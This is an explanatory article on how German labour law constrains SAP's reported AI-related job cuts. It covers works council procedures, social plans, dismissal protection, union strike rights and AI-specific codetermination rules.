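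The signed text of the October 2026 agreement, with any annexes, would show whether it rules out dismissals in Germany. The first thing to check is the clause on operational dismissals, then its exceptions, the dates and the list of companies. The expiring agreement may also matter, because it could have its own continuation clause. If the framework is a works agreement, SAP must already make it available to its German staff, so employees can look up the clause now. Cornelißen advises them to ask the works council what their own agreement promises.

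## Can employee representatives block the cuts or reduce their number?

Employee representatives in Germany cannot veto the cuts. Once SAP has seriously tried to reach an agreement with the works council, it can decide alone how many jobs to cut. But the council can force SAP to compensate the people affected if the cuts are large enough, and it can delay the plan for months. SAP might accept a smaller number of cuts, or pay more compensation, to start sooner.

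If the October 2026 agreement contains no ban on compulsory redundancies, the works council must rely mainly on sections 111 to 112a of the Works Constitution Act. SAP has to follow these rules whatever else it has promised its staff.

### When staff cuts count as an operational change

In a company with more than 20 employees, the employer must inform the works council of any planned operational change (Betriebsänderung) that could seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff, and must discuss the plan with the council. If the company has more than 300 employees, the council can bring in an outside consultant. Section 111 lists five kinds of operational change, which the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice calls "alterations":

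1. reducing or closing a workplace, or an important part of it;
2. moving it;
3. merging it with another workplace or splitting it up;
4. making important changes to its organisation, purpose or equipment;
5. introducing entirely new work methods.

Staff cuts can count as reducing a workplace even if every office stays open. The Act does not set a number for this, so the Federal Labour Court uses the figures from the rules on mass dismissals. In an office of 300 people, 26 job cuts would be enough. For larger workplaces, the court also requires cuts of at least 5% of the staff. *Interessenausgleich und Sozialplan*, law firm CMS's restructuring guide, applies this minimum to workplaces with more than 600 employees. The guide cites a ruling from March 2006, and Boemke's lecture slides, *Mitbestimmungsrecht I*, still gave the 5% figure in winter 2025.

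These percentages apply to each workplace, not to SAP as a whole. A programme that cuts 9% of jobs worldwide could cut 15% at one German site and 3% at another, and the cuts at the second site might not count as an operational change on their own.

SAP could not avoid the rules by cutting in small steps, because the courts add together rounds of cuts that come from a single planning decision. According to CMS, they look at whether the rounds have the same aim, whether the company planned them at around the same time, and whether they follow each other within weeks or months. Two rounds of 4% in spring and autumn 2027 would probably count as 8%, since SAP would have planned both as part of the same AI reorganisation. The 2024 programme, which ended in early 2025, would be much harder to include.

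The reorganisation might also count as an operational change for a reason other than the job losses. Kluge Seminare (2024), a training provider, gives the use of AI as an example of new work methods. CMS is more cautious and says digitalisation projects need to be assessed case by case. A chatbot that helps developers look up documentation would be unlikely to qualify, but replacing teams of programmers with a few people who supervise AI agents might. According to Cornelißen, Bloomberg also reported that chief executive Christian Klein wants to fundamentally change how SAP develops and sells software. If he makes that change, SAP would have trouble arguing that it is only reducing staff. That distinction can decide whether the works council can force SAP to pay compensation.

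### The attempt to agree on the number

For an operational change, SAP must try to reach a reconciliation of interests (Interessenausgleich) with the works council, a written agreement on whether, when and how the change goes ahead. It usually describes the organisation before and after the change and sets out how many jobs each department loses, with dates for transfers and dismissals. According to Kluge Seminare, it can also set a maximum number of job losses and specify whether they happen through voluntary termination agreements or dismissals. If the council negotiates a lower number, this agreement would normally include it.

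SAP does not have to sign it, though it does have to go through the whole procedure:

1. SAP presents its plan to the works council and negotiates with it directly.
2. If they do not agree, either side can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate. They can also skip this step.
3. If there is still no agreement, SAP must take the matter to a conciliation board (Einigungsstelle), a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.
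4. The board hears proposals from both sides and tries to broker a deal.
5. If that fails too, SAP has made its attempt and can carry out its plan with the original number.

The procedure can take up to six months, according to CMS, and SAP must negotiate with a real willingness to agree. If SAP starts dismissing employees before the procedure is finished, those employees can claim compensation.

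The conciliation board cannot impose a lower number of job cuts because German law leaves the decision to restructure to the employer. Article 12 of the constitution protects the freedom to run a business, which includes deciding how many people it needs. The works council can argue that a department will not cope with 20% fewer staff, and its consultant can supply supporting figures. SAP has to hear these arguments but may reject them.

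SAP would still benefit from a signed agreement, because the two sides can attach a list of the employees SAP will dismiss. If one of them goes to court, the judge presumes that SAP had operational reasons for the dismissal and checks the choice of that person only for gross errors. This protection matters to a company facing hundreds of lawsuits, so the council can ask for fewer cuts in return. But works councils rarely like to sign such a list, because they would be helping to pick which colleagues lose their jobs. A points system for age, length of service and other social criteria is easier to accept. It also limits court review, but only of the choice between employees.

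A maximum number of job cuts in a reconciliation of interests gives employees limited protection. If SAP agrees to cut no more than 800 jobs and then cuts 900, employees who lose their jobs because of the breach can sue for compensation under section 113, unless SAP had compelling reasons, but they do not automatically get their jobs back. Under section 112, only the social plan automatically has the force of a works agreement. A council that wants to secure the maximum should therefore also put it in a works agreement, if SAP is willing to sign one.

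### The social plan

A social plan (Sozialplan) compensates employees for financial losses from the operational change. Severance pay is usually the main part, but a plan can also cover lower pay in a new post, lost pension rights or the cost of a longer commute. If SAP and the works council do not agree on a plan, the conciliation board can impose one.

The members first vote without the chair, who joins a second vote if there is no majority. Each side has the same number of members, so the chair will often decide between two proposals for the severance budget, which gives both sides an incentive to make proposals that a neutral person would find reasonable.

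According to CMS, the total payments set by the conciliation board may not exceed the employees' combined losses, but must at least ease them noticeably. The board must also ensure that the payments do not put the company or the remaining jobs at risk. SAP is too profitable to argue convincingly that a normal severance budget would endanger it.

Employees' job prospects are a more promising argument for SAP. The board has to take them into account, and CMS points out that a shortage of skilled workers can reduce the loss that a plan needs to cover. SAP could say that its developers will soon find well-paid work elsewhere. The council could answer that SAP is cutting their jobs because AI can do more of this work, and that other software companies are using the same technology. SAP would struggle to argue both that AI reduces the need for programmers and that its own will easily find other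 jobs.

In an imposed plan, the board must exclude employees from payments if they refuse reasonable work elsewhere in the company or group. A job is not unreasonable just because it is in another town, so a developer in Walldorf who refuses a similar job in Berlin could lose the severance pay unless other circumstances, such as caring for a relative, make the move unreasonable. SAP and the council can agree on more lenient rules if they negotiate the plan themselves.

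The October 2026 agreement could weaken the council's position here. The Federal Labour Court held in 1997 that an employer and works council can agree on a social plan in advance for changes they can foresee only in outline. Insofar as such a plan covers a later change, the council can no longer demand another one. If the October agreement already fixes severance for cuts of this kind, SAP could argue before the conciliation board that there is nothing left to decide. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the agreement's text, but it is worth considering because IG Metall has complained that the agreement mainly regulates severance.

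Any programme for employees who volunteer to leave would probably be in a separate agreement. CMS advises employers to keep such programmes out of the social plan, along with bonuses for employees who leave quickly or promise not to sue. These payments do not count towards the amount SAP owes under the social plan. SAP could offer volunteers much more than the social plan provides, as long as it does not use the extra money to shrink the plan.

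### Cutting 600 or 1,200 jobs in a workplace of 10,000

A works council cannot always force an employer to accept a social plan. If an operational change consists only of staff cuts, section 112a requires a higher number of departures before a conciliation board can impose a plan. In a workplace with more than 500 employees, the employer must be cutting at least 10% of the staff, and no fewer than 60 people. Krause (2012), a teaching paper, gives the same figures as the ministry's translation, which reflects the law in September 2022.

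Take an illustrative SAP workplace with 10,000 employees. The 5% mark is then 500 people and the 10% mark is 1,000. For the money, assume that the employees who leave earn €7,500 a month and have worked at SAP for 12 years, and that severance follows a common formula:

severance = monthly pay × years of service × factor

With a factor of 0.5, each person gets €7,500 × 12 × 0.5 = €45,000. The factor is an assumption, not SAP's offer.

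| | 600 jobs | 1,200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the workplace | 6% | 12% |
| Must SAP attempt a reconciliation of interests? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the board impose a social plan for staff cuts alone? | No | Yes |
| Can it do so if SAP also makes important organisational changes? | Yes | Yes |
| Severance at a factor of 0.5 | €27 million, if SAP agrees to pay or the board can impose a plan | €54 million |
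| Severance at a factor of 1.0 | €54 million, on the same condition | €108 million |

If SAP cuts 600 jobs, it must negotiate over the number and timing, but it could refuse to pay severance under a social plan, at least if it is only reducing staff. If it cuts 1,200, the conciliation board can require it to pay severance.

Bloomberg reported that the cuts would affect 9% of the global workforce. Cutting the same share of this workplace would remove 900 jobs, which also falls into the gap. SAP is unlikely to spread the cuts that evenly, because the reported quotas differ between departments. Still, someone planning the cuts would notice that going from 999 departures to 1,000 could sharply increase the total cost.

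SAP cannot stay under the 10% threshold by replacing dismissals with voluntary exits. Section 112a counts termination agreements as dismissals if the employer prompts them because of the operational change. If SAP dismisses 200 people and persuades another 1,000 to sign such agreements, all 1,200 count toward the threshold and a social plan can follow.

Employees who resign entirely on their own initiative do not count, and neither do ordinary retirements. If SAP wanted to cut 1,200 jobs in this workplace and did not replace anyone who left, its global turnover rate of 5.6% would remove about 560 people within a year. If all of them held jobs that SAP wanted to cut, it would need only 640 further departures, or 6.4% of the staff. Many would leave teams that SAP did not want to shrink, and turnover in Germany may be lower. But by cutting jobs slowly, SAP could reduce the workforce by 12% and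 still argue that no board can impose a social plan.

Krause (2012), in *Mitbestimmung in wirtschaftlichen Angelegenheiten III*, cites a 1995 Federal Labour Court ruling that allows a social plan to pay severance to employees who are dismissed but not to those who resign. However, the plan must treat a resignation that the employer prompted like a dismissal. A general remark about difficult times would probably not count as prompting. An employee in Walldorf who expects to lose their job and resigns in January, before SAP has announced anything, could therefore miss out on severance that a colleague gets in June.

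The council can best avoid the 10% mark by showing that SAP is doing more than cutting staff. The mark does not apply if SAP also makes important changes to how the workplace operates or introduces entirely new work methods, provided these could seriously disadvantage many employees. A conciliation board could then impose a social plan even for 600 cuts. SAP might reply that AI tools are gradually improving existing work and that departments are only getting smaller. Klein, the chief executive, has spoken of a very large transformation, which would not help that argument, but the council would still need evidence of what is changing in a given office.

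The council would also look at what SAP paid before. CMS lists past practice among the main influences on severance, along with the industry, the region and the labour market. For the Walldorf engineer who joined in 2005 and earns €7,500 a month, a factor of 0.5 would mean about €82,500 after 22 years. In 2024, SAP reportedly offered long-serving employees a special payment of 33.5 monthly salaries, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. Employees will compare any new severance table with that offer, even though it was for leaving voluntarily.

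### What delay costs SAP

JPMorgan analyst Toby Ogg estimated the savings by assuming that each employee costs SAP €150,000 a year, or €12,500 a month. On that basis, delaying 1,200 job cuts would cost SAP €15 million a month, or €90 million over six months. Raising the severance factor from 0.5 to 1.0 would cost €54 million, so SAP would save money overall if the higher offer shortened the talks by four months.

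The cost of delay also helps the council when it has no right to a social plan. Delaying 600 job cuts by four months would cost SAP €30 million, more than the €27 million for severance at a factor of 0.5. SAP might well agree to a social plan for that reason, even though nobody could force it to.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the cost of delay. People whose jobs are at risk are still developing and selling software, so SAP gets something for their salaries. But CMS regularly sees works councils slow down talks on the operational change to get more money for the social plan, so the tactic evidently works often enough to worry employers.

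The works council can offer speed in exchange for money only if it negotiates the reconciliation of interests and the social plan together. Once it has signed the reconciliation of interests, SAP can go ahead with the cuts, and the council can no longer make that offer. Kluge Seminare therefore advises works councils to conclude both agreements at the same time. This is especially important with 600 cuts, because if the council signs early, employees could end up with no severance.

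Delay is also hard on employees. Those who don't know whether they will still have a job in the summer may put off buying a house or take a worse job elsewhere. Those hoping for a severance offer like the one in 2024 would presumably want the council to settle quickly. This limits how long the council can prolong the talks.

Even after an agreement, SAP must consult the council before each dismissal, or the notice is void. The council can object within a week if the employee could take another post or retrain. SAP may still dismiss the employee, but someone who challenges the dismissal in court can normally ask to stay in their job until the case ends. SAP also needs the council's consent to transfer employees. The council may refuse only for certain reasons, and a labour court can override its refusal. Moving hundreds of employees into new roles is much easier if the council cooperates.

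All this can make the cuts considerably more expensive, but it might not reduce their number much. At a factor of 0.5, severance for the employee in the example is less than four months of what they cost SAP. Even at a factor of 1.5, SAP would recover the €135,000 in about eleven months. A company that expects to manage without someone for the next ten years is unlikely to keep them just to avoid paying severance.

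The number of cuts is more likely to fall if the council can show that certain teams are needed, or that their members could fill vacancies SAP would otherwise hire for. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much the council achieved. If SAP proposes 1,200 cuts and settles for 1,000, it may have given up 200 cuts it wanted, or it may have inflated its opening figure to leave room for concessions.

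### What the supervisory board can do

Employees hold half of the 18 seats on SAP's supervisory board, but the shareholders' side can outvote them. Under SAP's articles of incorporation of May 2023 (SAP, 2023), the SE works council formally appoints the employee members. The chair must come from the shareholders' side and has the casting vote in a tie, so if all the employee members opposed a restructuring and all the shareholder members supported it, the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, would decide.

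The nine employee members would also have to agree among themselves to reach a tie. SAP currently lists five Germans and one member each from Belgium, the Czech Republic, France and Spain. Andreas Hahn chairs the SE works council and helps lead ver.di's group at SAP, and Eberhard Schick sits on the works council of SAP SE. But the nine also include SAP's chief security officer and its head of people transformation management. They might disagree about a restructuring, particularly if sparing jobs in one country means cutting more in another.

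The board might not vote on the programme itself. Under the 2023 articles, job cuts and restructurings are not on the list of transactions that need its approval. The list does include large acquisitions, some borrowing, investments beyond the agreed plan, and the annual plan for the whole group. The board can add other types of transaction, and SAP has had newer articles since May 2024, so a specific approval requirement may exist elsewhere.

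The supervisory board has an indirect say through the annual plan, which includes the budget. The cost of a programme as large as the one in 2024 would be hard to leave out. If insiders are right that SAP will announce the cuts in late January, the board may see their cost in the 2027 plan before most employees hear anything official. The employee members could then ask how many of the cuts would fall in Germany, or why SAP had budgeted for dismissals but not retraining. They could also vote against the budget, but the chair's casting vote would break a tie.

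The employee members' influence over appointments might be more useful. The board has to find successors for the product and sales chiefs, and the committee that prepares these appointments has four employee and four shareholder members. The shareholders' side could again use the casting vote in the full board, but it would probably prefer new executives to start with broad support. That gives the employee members a chance to bring up the job cuts, even though they have no right to stop them.

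### The court case over union seats

On 18 October 2022, the European Court of Justice ruled for IG Metall and ver.di in a case about how trade unions get their seats on SAP's supervisory board (C-677/20). The ruling gave employees no additional votes on the board.

Before SAP became a European company in 2014, it had a board of 16 under German codetermination law. Employees filled two of their eight seats through a separate ballot for candidates nominated by trade unions. The German Co-Determination Act no longer applies to SAP SE, according to its governance page. The equal split of seats between shareholders and employees now rests on a March 2014 agreement with employee representatives, which kept the separate ballot for a board of 18. The agreement also allowed SAP to reduce the board to 12 members, in which case unions could still nominate candidates but would lose the separate ballot.

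Without a separate ballot, union nominees would have to compete with all other candidates, and they could easily lose in a company where most employees vote for independent lists.

A 2001 EU directive requires a company that converts itself into a European company (SE) to preserve all elements of employee involvement at no less than their previous level. The court decided that SAP therefore had to keep the separate ballot for union nominees, even on a smaller board, because German law made that ballot part of the protection. Keeping only the unions' right to nominate candidates was not enough. The court also said that this right must be open to all unions represented in the SE and its subsidiaries, not just German ones.

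Germany's Federal Labour Court then declared the rules for the smaller board invalid, so the unions can count on some board members who did not get their seats through a works council list. Those members can question the executives and see the budget, but in a vote on job cuts they would hold some of the same nine employee votes.

### Could the unions strike over severance?

IG Metall or ver.di could call a strike for a collective agreement on severance, even while SAP is negotiating with the works council. This may partly explain trend.at's statement that the number of cuts could change in negotiations with trade unions. Unions have no formal part in the reconciliation of interests or the ordinary social plan, but they can demand a "Tarifsozialplan", a collective agreement with the contents of a social plan.

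The Federal Labour Court ruled on 24 April 2007 that unions may strike for severance pay, retraining and longer notice periods. *Tarifsozialplan* (Zeppenfeld, 2024), written from an employer's perspective, explains that unions do not have to wait for the works council to finish its talks. The courts also do not check whether the demands are excessive, unless the union is deliberately trying to destroy the company economically.

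Lower courts have since widened the right to strike for such an agreement. In 2017 a regional labour court in Hamm decided that a union can do so even if the employer's plan does not amount to an operational change. In the example with 600 cuts, a union could therefore strike for severance that a conciliation board has no power to impose. In 2018 the regional court in Hesse added that an employer cannot stop a strike by pointing to damaged customer relationships, an argument a software company might otherwise have tried.

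The prevailing view among German lawyers is that a union may not strike against the decision to cut jobs itself. The Federal Labour Court has not ruled on the question, and some legal writers close to the unions disagree. In 2019 the regional labour court for Baden-Württemberg, the state where SAP has its headquarters, confirmed that a union may not strike over the core business decision, but it allowed a union to demand that an employer keep a site open for longer than planned.

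In practice, a strike could reduce the number of job cuts even if the union's demands formally concern only their consequences. If a union demanded a two-year notice period and a severance factor of 3, for example, SAP might decide that many of the cuts were no longer worth making. In the 2007 case, the court accepted that the demands taken together might have made the employer's plan pointless, but it still refused to review how high they were.

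Unions must also negotiate seriously before they strike, and one unlawful demand makes the whole strike unlawful. They may not strike over matters that an existing collective agreement already covers, a rule that often protects employers in the metal industry. Without a collective agreement, SAP would probably not have this protection, although its distance from the unions has spared it regular pay strikes.

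The larger obstacle is winning support among the staff. Zeppenfeld notes that the unions' own material describes high membership as a condition for forcing such an agreement. Since the late 1990s, IG Metall has promoted a joint approach in which the works council negotiates the statutory social plan while the union threatens to strike for a better one. That requires the two to cooperate closely, but at SAP the union has publicly criticised a deal that the employee representatives signed less than three months ago. The union would also have to persuade software developers to strike, many of whom have never belonged to a union and some of whom are hoping for a generous offer to leave.

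## Can SAP dismiss people in Germany because AI does their work?

SAP can dismiss employees in Germany because AI does their work, but only if it can prove that the work has permanently disappeared and that it has no other suitable job for them. Proving this is fairly easy if a system has taken over a whole task, but much harder if SAP only expects a team to work faster. Wanting to spend the money on AI is not enough by itself.

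This test applies with or without a job guarantee. Anyone who gets notice can contest the dismissal without help from the works council or a union, so SAP might have to prove its reasons hundreds of times.

### The test for a compulsory redundancy

The Protection Against Dismissal Act (Kündigungsschutzgesetz) covers employees who have worked for a company for more than six months. Section 1, as printed in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*, allows an employer to dismiss them for operational reasons only if those reasons are urgent and rule out keeping them. A labour court checks four things:

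1. The employer has made a business decision that changes how much work there is or how it gets done.
2. Because of that decision, the need for the employee's work disappears permanently, at the latest by the end of the notice period.
3. The company has no vacant post that the employee could fill, even after reasonable retraining or on different terms.
4. The employer has chosen fairly among comparable employees.

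SAP has to prove the operational reasons for a dismissal. An employee who thinks SAP chose the wrong person has to prove it, but SAP must explain its choice on request.

Judges intervene in a business decision only if it is obviously unreasonable or arbitrary, so they would not consider whether customers prefer to talk to a person or whether SAP is spending too much on AI. But if "we will employ 500 fewer people" counted as a complete business decision, an employer could justify any dismissal by announcing it. The courts therefore demand more detail the closer a decision comes to being only a decision to dismiss people. When a company closes a product line, the work clearly ends, but when it deletes one post and spreads the tasks among colleagues, it has to show which tasks disappear, how much time the others take and how the colleagues will manage them within normal working hours.

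LArbG Nürnberg's *Wirksamkeit betriebsbedingter Kündigung bei Wegfall des Beschäftigungsbedarfs* (2026), a ruling of 22 April by the regional labour court in Nuremberg, confirms that an employer dismissing someone for operational reasons must show in detail that the need for the employee's work has disappeared completely and permanently. Restructuring a department or giving the tasks to someone else is not enough.

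The same ruling rejects exchange dismissals (Austauschkündigungen), in which an employer hands an employee's tasks to outsiders but continues to direct how they do the work. But German courts have for decades accepted replacing people with machines as a business decision. The rule could still apply if SAP replaced a team with an AI system and agency workers who corrected the system's answers on SAP's instructions.

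The search for another post covers the whole company, not just the employee's site. It does not normally extend to other companies in the group, so someone at SAP Deutschland SE & Co. KG could not usually insist on a vacancy at SAP SE unless a contract or works agreement gave them that right. SAP also does not have to create a post or promote anyone. Since July it has mostly been hiring for AI roles, which leaves few vacancies that a displaced support worker or salesperson could fill after a few months' training.

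If SAP has a suitable post on different terms, it has to offer that post before ending the employment altogether. It can do this by giving notice and offering a new contract at the same time. The employee may accept "with reservation" within three weeks and ask a court to review the new terms. An engineer offered a job with four days of travel a week could therefore start the job and contest the new terms, instead of having to choose between travelling and unemployment.

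### Choosing among comparable employees

If SAP needs only 80 of 100 similar developers, it has to consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability when choosing whom to dismiss, and cannot simply keep the best 80. The people who least need social protection go first. The Act does not set weights for these criteria, so many employers use a points system.

An invented scheme might give one point per year of service, half a point per year of age, five points per child and ten for a severe disability. A 48-year-old engineer with two children who joined in 2005 would have 56 points in 2027. A 28-year-old colleague without children who joined in 2024 would have 17. If they do comparable work, SAP would have to dismiss the younger engineer first, even if that engineer is much better at working with AI.

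SAP could try to exempt the younger colleague. The Act lets an employer leave out people whose knowledge, skills or performance it has a legitimate interest in keeping, and people it needs for a balanced staff structure. SAP would have to explain what it would lose without each of them. It could probably protect a few specialists in training AI models this way, but probably not everyone under 35 who is comfortable with a coding assistant.

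The departmental quotas that an insider described to WirtschaftsWoche complicate the selection, because SAP has to compare similar employees across the whole workplace. If a department with a 20% quota employs a developer with 56 points, and a neighbouring department without cuts employs a comparable developer with 17 points, SAP may have to dismiss the second developer and transfer the first. SAP may therefore be legally unable to dismiss the people its managers list as easiest to do without. Voluntary exits avoid this problem, because SAP does not have to apply the four criteria to people who agree to leave.

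### Three possible reasons at SAP

Suppose 50 SAP employees answer 100,000 routine customer enquiries a year, or 2,000 each, and SAP introduces an AI system that handles 95% of them. If the remaining 5,000 are the difficult ones and each takes four times as long as the average enquiry did before, they are still enough work for ten people, so SAP could justify 40 dismissals but not 50.

SAP would have to prove that it has decided to use the system permanently, when the system takes over, how many enquiries it handles and who deals with the rest. Records from several months of real operation would be good evidence. SAP could give notice before the changeover if its plans were firm and the work would be gone by the end of the notice period, but a promising pilot project would probably not be enough. If the system failed during the notice period, the employees could usually demand their jobs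 back. Long-serving staff can have a notice period of seven months, so this could well happen to them.

If SAP expects AI to make a development team of 100 people 20% faster, even the number of people it would still need is open to argument. If everyone produces 20% more per hour, about 83 people can do the work of 100. If each task takes 20% less time, 80 can. If AI cuts only the time spent writing code by 20%, and coding takes up, say, 40% of the team's time, the saving is 8% and SAP needs 92 people.

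SAP would have to show how it measured the gain in this team's own work and how the remaining developers would cope without regular overtime. It would also have to show that it wants the same amount of software from fewer people. SAP is free to decide that, but chief executive Christian Klein has argued for months that the company must move faster to keep up with its competitors, so a dismissed developer's lawyer would ask why SAP does not use the time saved to finish products sooner. Of the three reasons, this is probably the hardest for SAP to support with evidence. Product development is also one of the main areas where Bloomberg's sources expect cuts.

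SAP might want to cut jobs to pay for AI spending. At €150,000 per employee, cutting 100 jobs would free €15 million a year for computing power, but the work would still need to be done. If the 100 people maintain software that SAP still sells, someone has to keep maintaining it, and the dismissals would fail unless SAP could show how the remaining employees would absorb the work.

SAP could, however, decide to stop developing an older product and put the money into AI. The work on that product would then end, and a court would not examine whether AI was the better investment. SAP's billions in profit would not matter either, because an employer does not need to be losing money to dismiss people. Employees could quote what the executive board wrote in July about a balance between investing and saving, but the case would depend on what happened to their tasks.

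SAP would probably combine these reasons. It does not have to state any of them in the notice of dismissal, but it has to explain them to the works council beforehand and to the court if the employee sues.

If the works council signed a list of names with the reconciliation of interests, the burden of proof would shift to the developer, who would have to prove that the team still needs 100 people. Few employees have the figures for that. The presumption in SAP's favour lapses if circumstances change substantially after the signing, for example if SAP abandons the AI tool on which it based the cuts.

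### Few rulings to go by

There appear to be no published German rulings from 2024 to 2026 on a dismissal that the employer attributed to AI, so courts will presumably apply the rules they developed for earlier automation. Nobody knows yet how much proof of a productivity gain judges will require when the tool's maker replaces it every few months.

Some people may have lost their jobs because AI does their work, despite the lack of rulings. Employers need not mention AI when they give notice, and most dismissal cases in Germany end in a settlement.

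The Act also influences how much employees can ask for in a settlement. In the dismissal notice, an employer can offer half a month's pay per year of service if the employee does not sue. For the Walldorf engineer, that is €82,500, the same as under a social plan with a factor of 0.5. An employee who wins in court normally keeps the job. If the two sides can no longer reasonably work together, the court can end the contract and award up to 12 months' pay, or up to 18 months' pay for someone who is at least 55 and has at least 20 years' service. For someone on €7,500 a month, these maximums are €90,000 and €135,000. An employee who has a strong case and does not want to return to SAP could use these figures in negotiations.

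Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a dispute in Beijing over an employee who had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 the employer switched to automated collection with AI and dismissed the employee. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen the new technology itself and could not treat it as an outside event that made the contract impossible to perform. A German court would start from the opposite position, because the employer's own choice can justify a compulsory redundancy. The employee could still win in Germany, for example if the company had a vacancy that the employee could have learned to fill.

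### A planned reform for high earners

The law might change while SAP carries out its programme. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren* (2026) reports that Labour Minister Alexander Schweitzer presented a draft reform in November 2026, but that the plans are not final. Schebitz (2026), in *Kündigungsschutz für Gutverdiener*, reports that the draft would reduce dismissal protection for employees above a salary threshold and also covers severance. *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026), on the business site business-on.de, discusses a transition period. Wenckebach (2026), in *Reformpaket*, objects that the reform mainly benefits companies.

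SAP pays many of its developers well, so the threshold could affect them greatly. German law already gives weaker protection against dismissal to senior managers who can hire or fire people on their own authority. If such a manager wins a dismissal case, the employer can ask the court, without giving a reason, to end the contract in return for severance. If parliament extended that rule to high earners, SAP could end a highly paid engineer's contract by paying severance, even if it failed to prove that AI had replaced the engineer.

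### What the works council can do about the AI itself

Since 2021, three provisions of the Works Constitution Act have mentioned AI by name, as JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* notes. They deal with experts, information and selection rules. Works councils' older rights over monitoring technology, training and dismissals can also apply when an employer introduces AI.

Where SAP needs the works council's agreement, the conciliation board's decision can replace it, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*. None of these rights lets the council stop a programme of job cuts as a whole.

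| Right | What it gives the council | Effect on a job cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, section 80(3) | Outside advice on AI | Informs |
| Consultation, section 90 | Early information and talks about planned AI | Informs |
| Monitoring technology, section 87(1) no. 6 | A say over systems that can monitor staff | Can delay |
| Selection rules, section 95(2a) | A say over the criteria, even if AI drafts them | Can delay; a breach can stop individual dismissals |
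| Training, section 97(2) | A say over training when SAP changes the work | Can delay; can make some dismissals unnecessary |
| Hearing, section 102 | The reasons for each dismissal and a week to respond | Delays; an omitted hearing stops the dismissal |

When a works council has to assess AI, the Act treats an expert as necessary, whereas on other subjects the council may have to argue that it needs one. The council still has to agree the details with SAP, such as the expert's fee. SAP's council could ask the expert to check whether a support system really handles 95% of enquiries, or whether a 20% gain was measured on easy tasks.

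Section 90 requires SAP to consult the council early enough to take its suggestions into account when planning. The council is entitled to the necessary documents and can ask how a new tool will change people's work. Its members must not disclose trade secrets that SAP has marked as confidential, so they could not simply pass the documents to a dismissed colleague's lawyer.

The works council's right over monitoring technology can cause SAP more trouble. The Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the law refers to devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance, but the courts include any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A coding assistant that records who used it and how often would qualify. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court allowed an employer to let staff use ChatGPT without the council's consent, because they used their own accounts and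 the employer could not see their activity. SAP could hardly run its own development tools through accounts it cannot monitor.

If SAP introduced such a tool without an agreement, the council could ask a court to stop its use. That would not automatically make a dismissal void, but SAP would struggle to prove that AI had permanently replaced someone's work if a court might still order it to switch the AI off. If the council refuses to agree, SAP can go to the conciliation board, which would probably allow the tool but limit how SAP may use the data. SAP may already have works agreements that cover many of its tools. The industry association Bitkom published a guide to such agreements, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), so they are not unusual among technology companies.

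SAP needs the works council's approval for general rules on whom to dismiss, and in a workplace with more than 500 employees the council can demand such rules itself. Under Section 95(2a), both rights also apply if SAP uses AI to draft the rules. If SAP dismissed someone in breach of an agreed rule and the council objected in writing within a week, the dismissal would be invalid. These rights therefore affect who is dismissed much more than how many people are.

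SAP is not allowed to let an algorithm decide whom to dismiss. In *Die Letztentscheidung muss zwingend ein Mensch treffen* (Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht, 2026), the employers' lawyer Jan Tibor Lelley, debating a lawyer for works councils, says a dismissal decided purely by AI is unlawful under EU data protection law. The debate also includes the demand that a person examine each case independently, beyond checking whether the result looks plausible. If software ranked 1,000 employees and a manager approved dismissing the bottom 100 in an afternoon, SAP would have difficulty showing that anyone had examined each case this way.

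The works council's right to a say over training fits SAP's plans best. It applies if AI changes a developer's job so that the developer's skills are no longer sufficient. If SAP and the council disagree about the training, the conciliation board decides. SAP could not easily argue that the developer was unable to do the new job while it was resisting a course that would teach the necessary skills. The right is less useful to a support worker whose task has disappeared entirely, because there is no changed job to train for.

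The council can propose retraining that support worker for other work to keep them employed. SAP may refuse, but it must give its reasons in writing, and weak reasons could later help the employee in court. The council can also require SAP to advertise vacancies internally. If SAP tried to hire a data scientist from outside without doing so, the council could refuse its consent, and SAP would have to ask a labour court to override the refusal. This might give the council useful leverage, since Klein wants 400 to 500 data scientists.

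### The hearing before each dismissal

The hearing under section 102 comes last, after SAP has chosen whom to dismiss. SAP must give the works council its reasons for each dismissal, and the notice is void if the hearing is missing, incomplete or inaccurate, according to Mondaq's *Dismissal for health reasons pitfalls surrounding the works council hearing*. In court, SAP generally cannot add reasons it knew about at the time but did not give the council. For example, if SAP told the council that an AI system had taken over the work and the system turned out to be unreliable, it could not justify the dismissal by citing a discontinued product instead.

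The works council can object to a dismissal if SAP chose poorly among employees, broke the selection rules, or could avoid the dismissal through another post, retraining or new contract terms. It cannot object because it thinks the AI strategy is a mistake. If SAP dismisses the employee despite an objection, it must attach the council's statement to the notice.

A works council's objection helps employees most if they sue, because it normally lets them stay in their job until the case ends, which can take years if there are appeals. SAP can ask the court to release it from keeping them on if the lawsuit has little chance of success, the cost is unreasonable or the objection is clearly unfounded. Without an objection, employees usually have to win in the first court before they can insist on working again, a right that ArbG Nürnberg's *Endurteil v. 18.06.2025* (2025) confirms.

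The works council has only one week to object to a dismissal, unless SAP agrees to more time. If SAP submitted 300 dismissals on a Monday, the council would have until the following Monday to examine every case and write an individual objection wherever it found a reason. If the council does not respond in time, the law treats its silence as consent.

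## When must SAP consult, and what if it acts too early?

SAP may already have a duty to consult employee representatives about the cuts, because the lists and quotas reported in November 2026 suggest that it has set a target. Starting the consultation late would have few legal consequences as long as SAP finishes it before dismissing anyone. If SAP gives notice too early, the dismissals are void, even if AI has replaced the work.

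SAP would face two overlapping procedures in Germany. One is the negotiation over an operational change, which ends with a reconciliation of interests or a failed attempt at one. The other comes from EU law, and far fewer dismissals are enough to trigger it.

### What the EU directive requires

The EU's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998), the Collective Redundancies Directive, covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual employee. Each member state chooses one of two thresholds. An employer reaches the first if, within 30 days, it dismisses at least 10 people in a workplace with 21 to 99 employees, at least 10% of the staff in one with 100 to 299, or at least 30 people in one with 300 or more. The second is 20 dismissals within 90 days, whatever the size of the workplace. Germany uses a version of the first.

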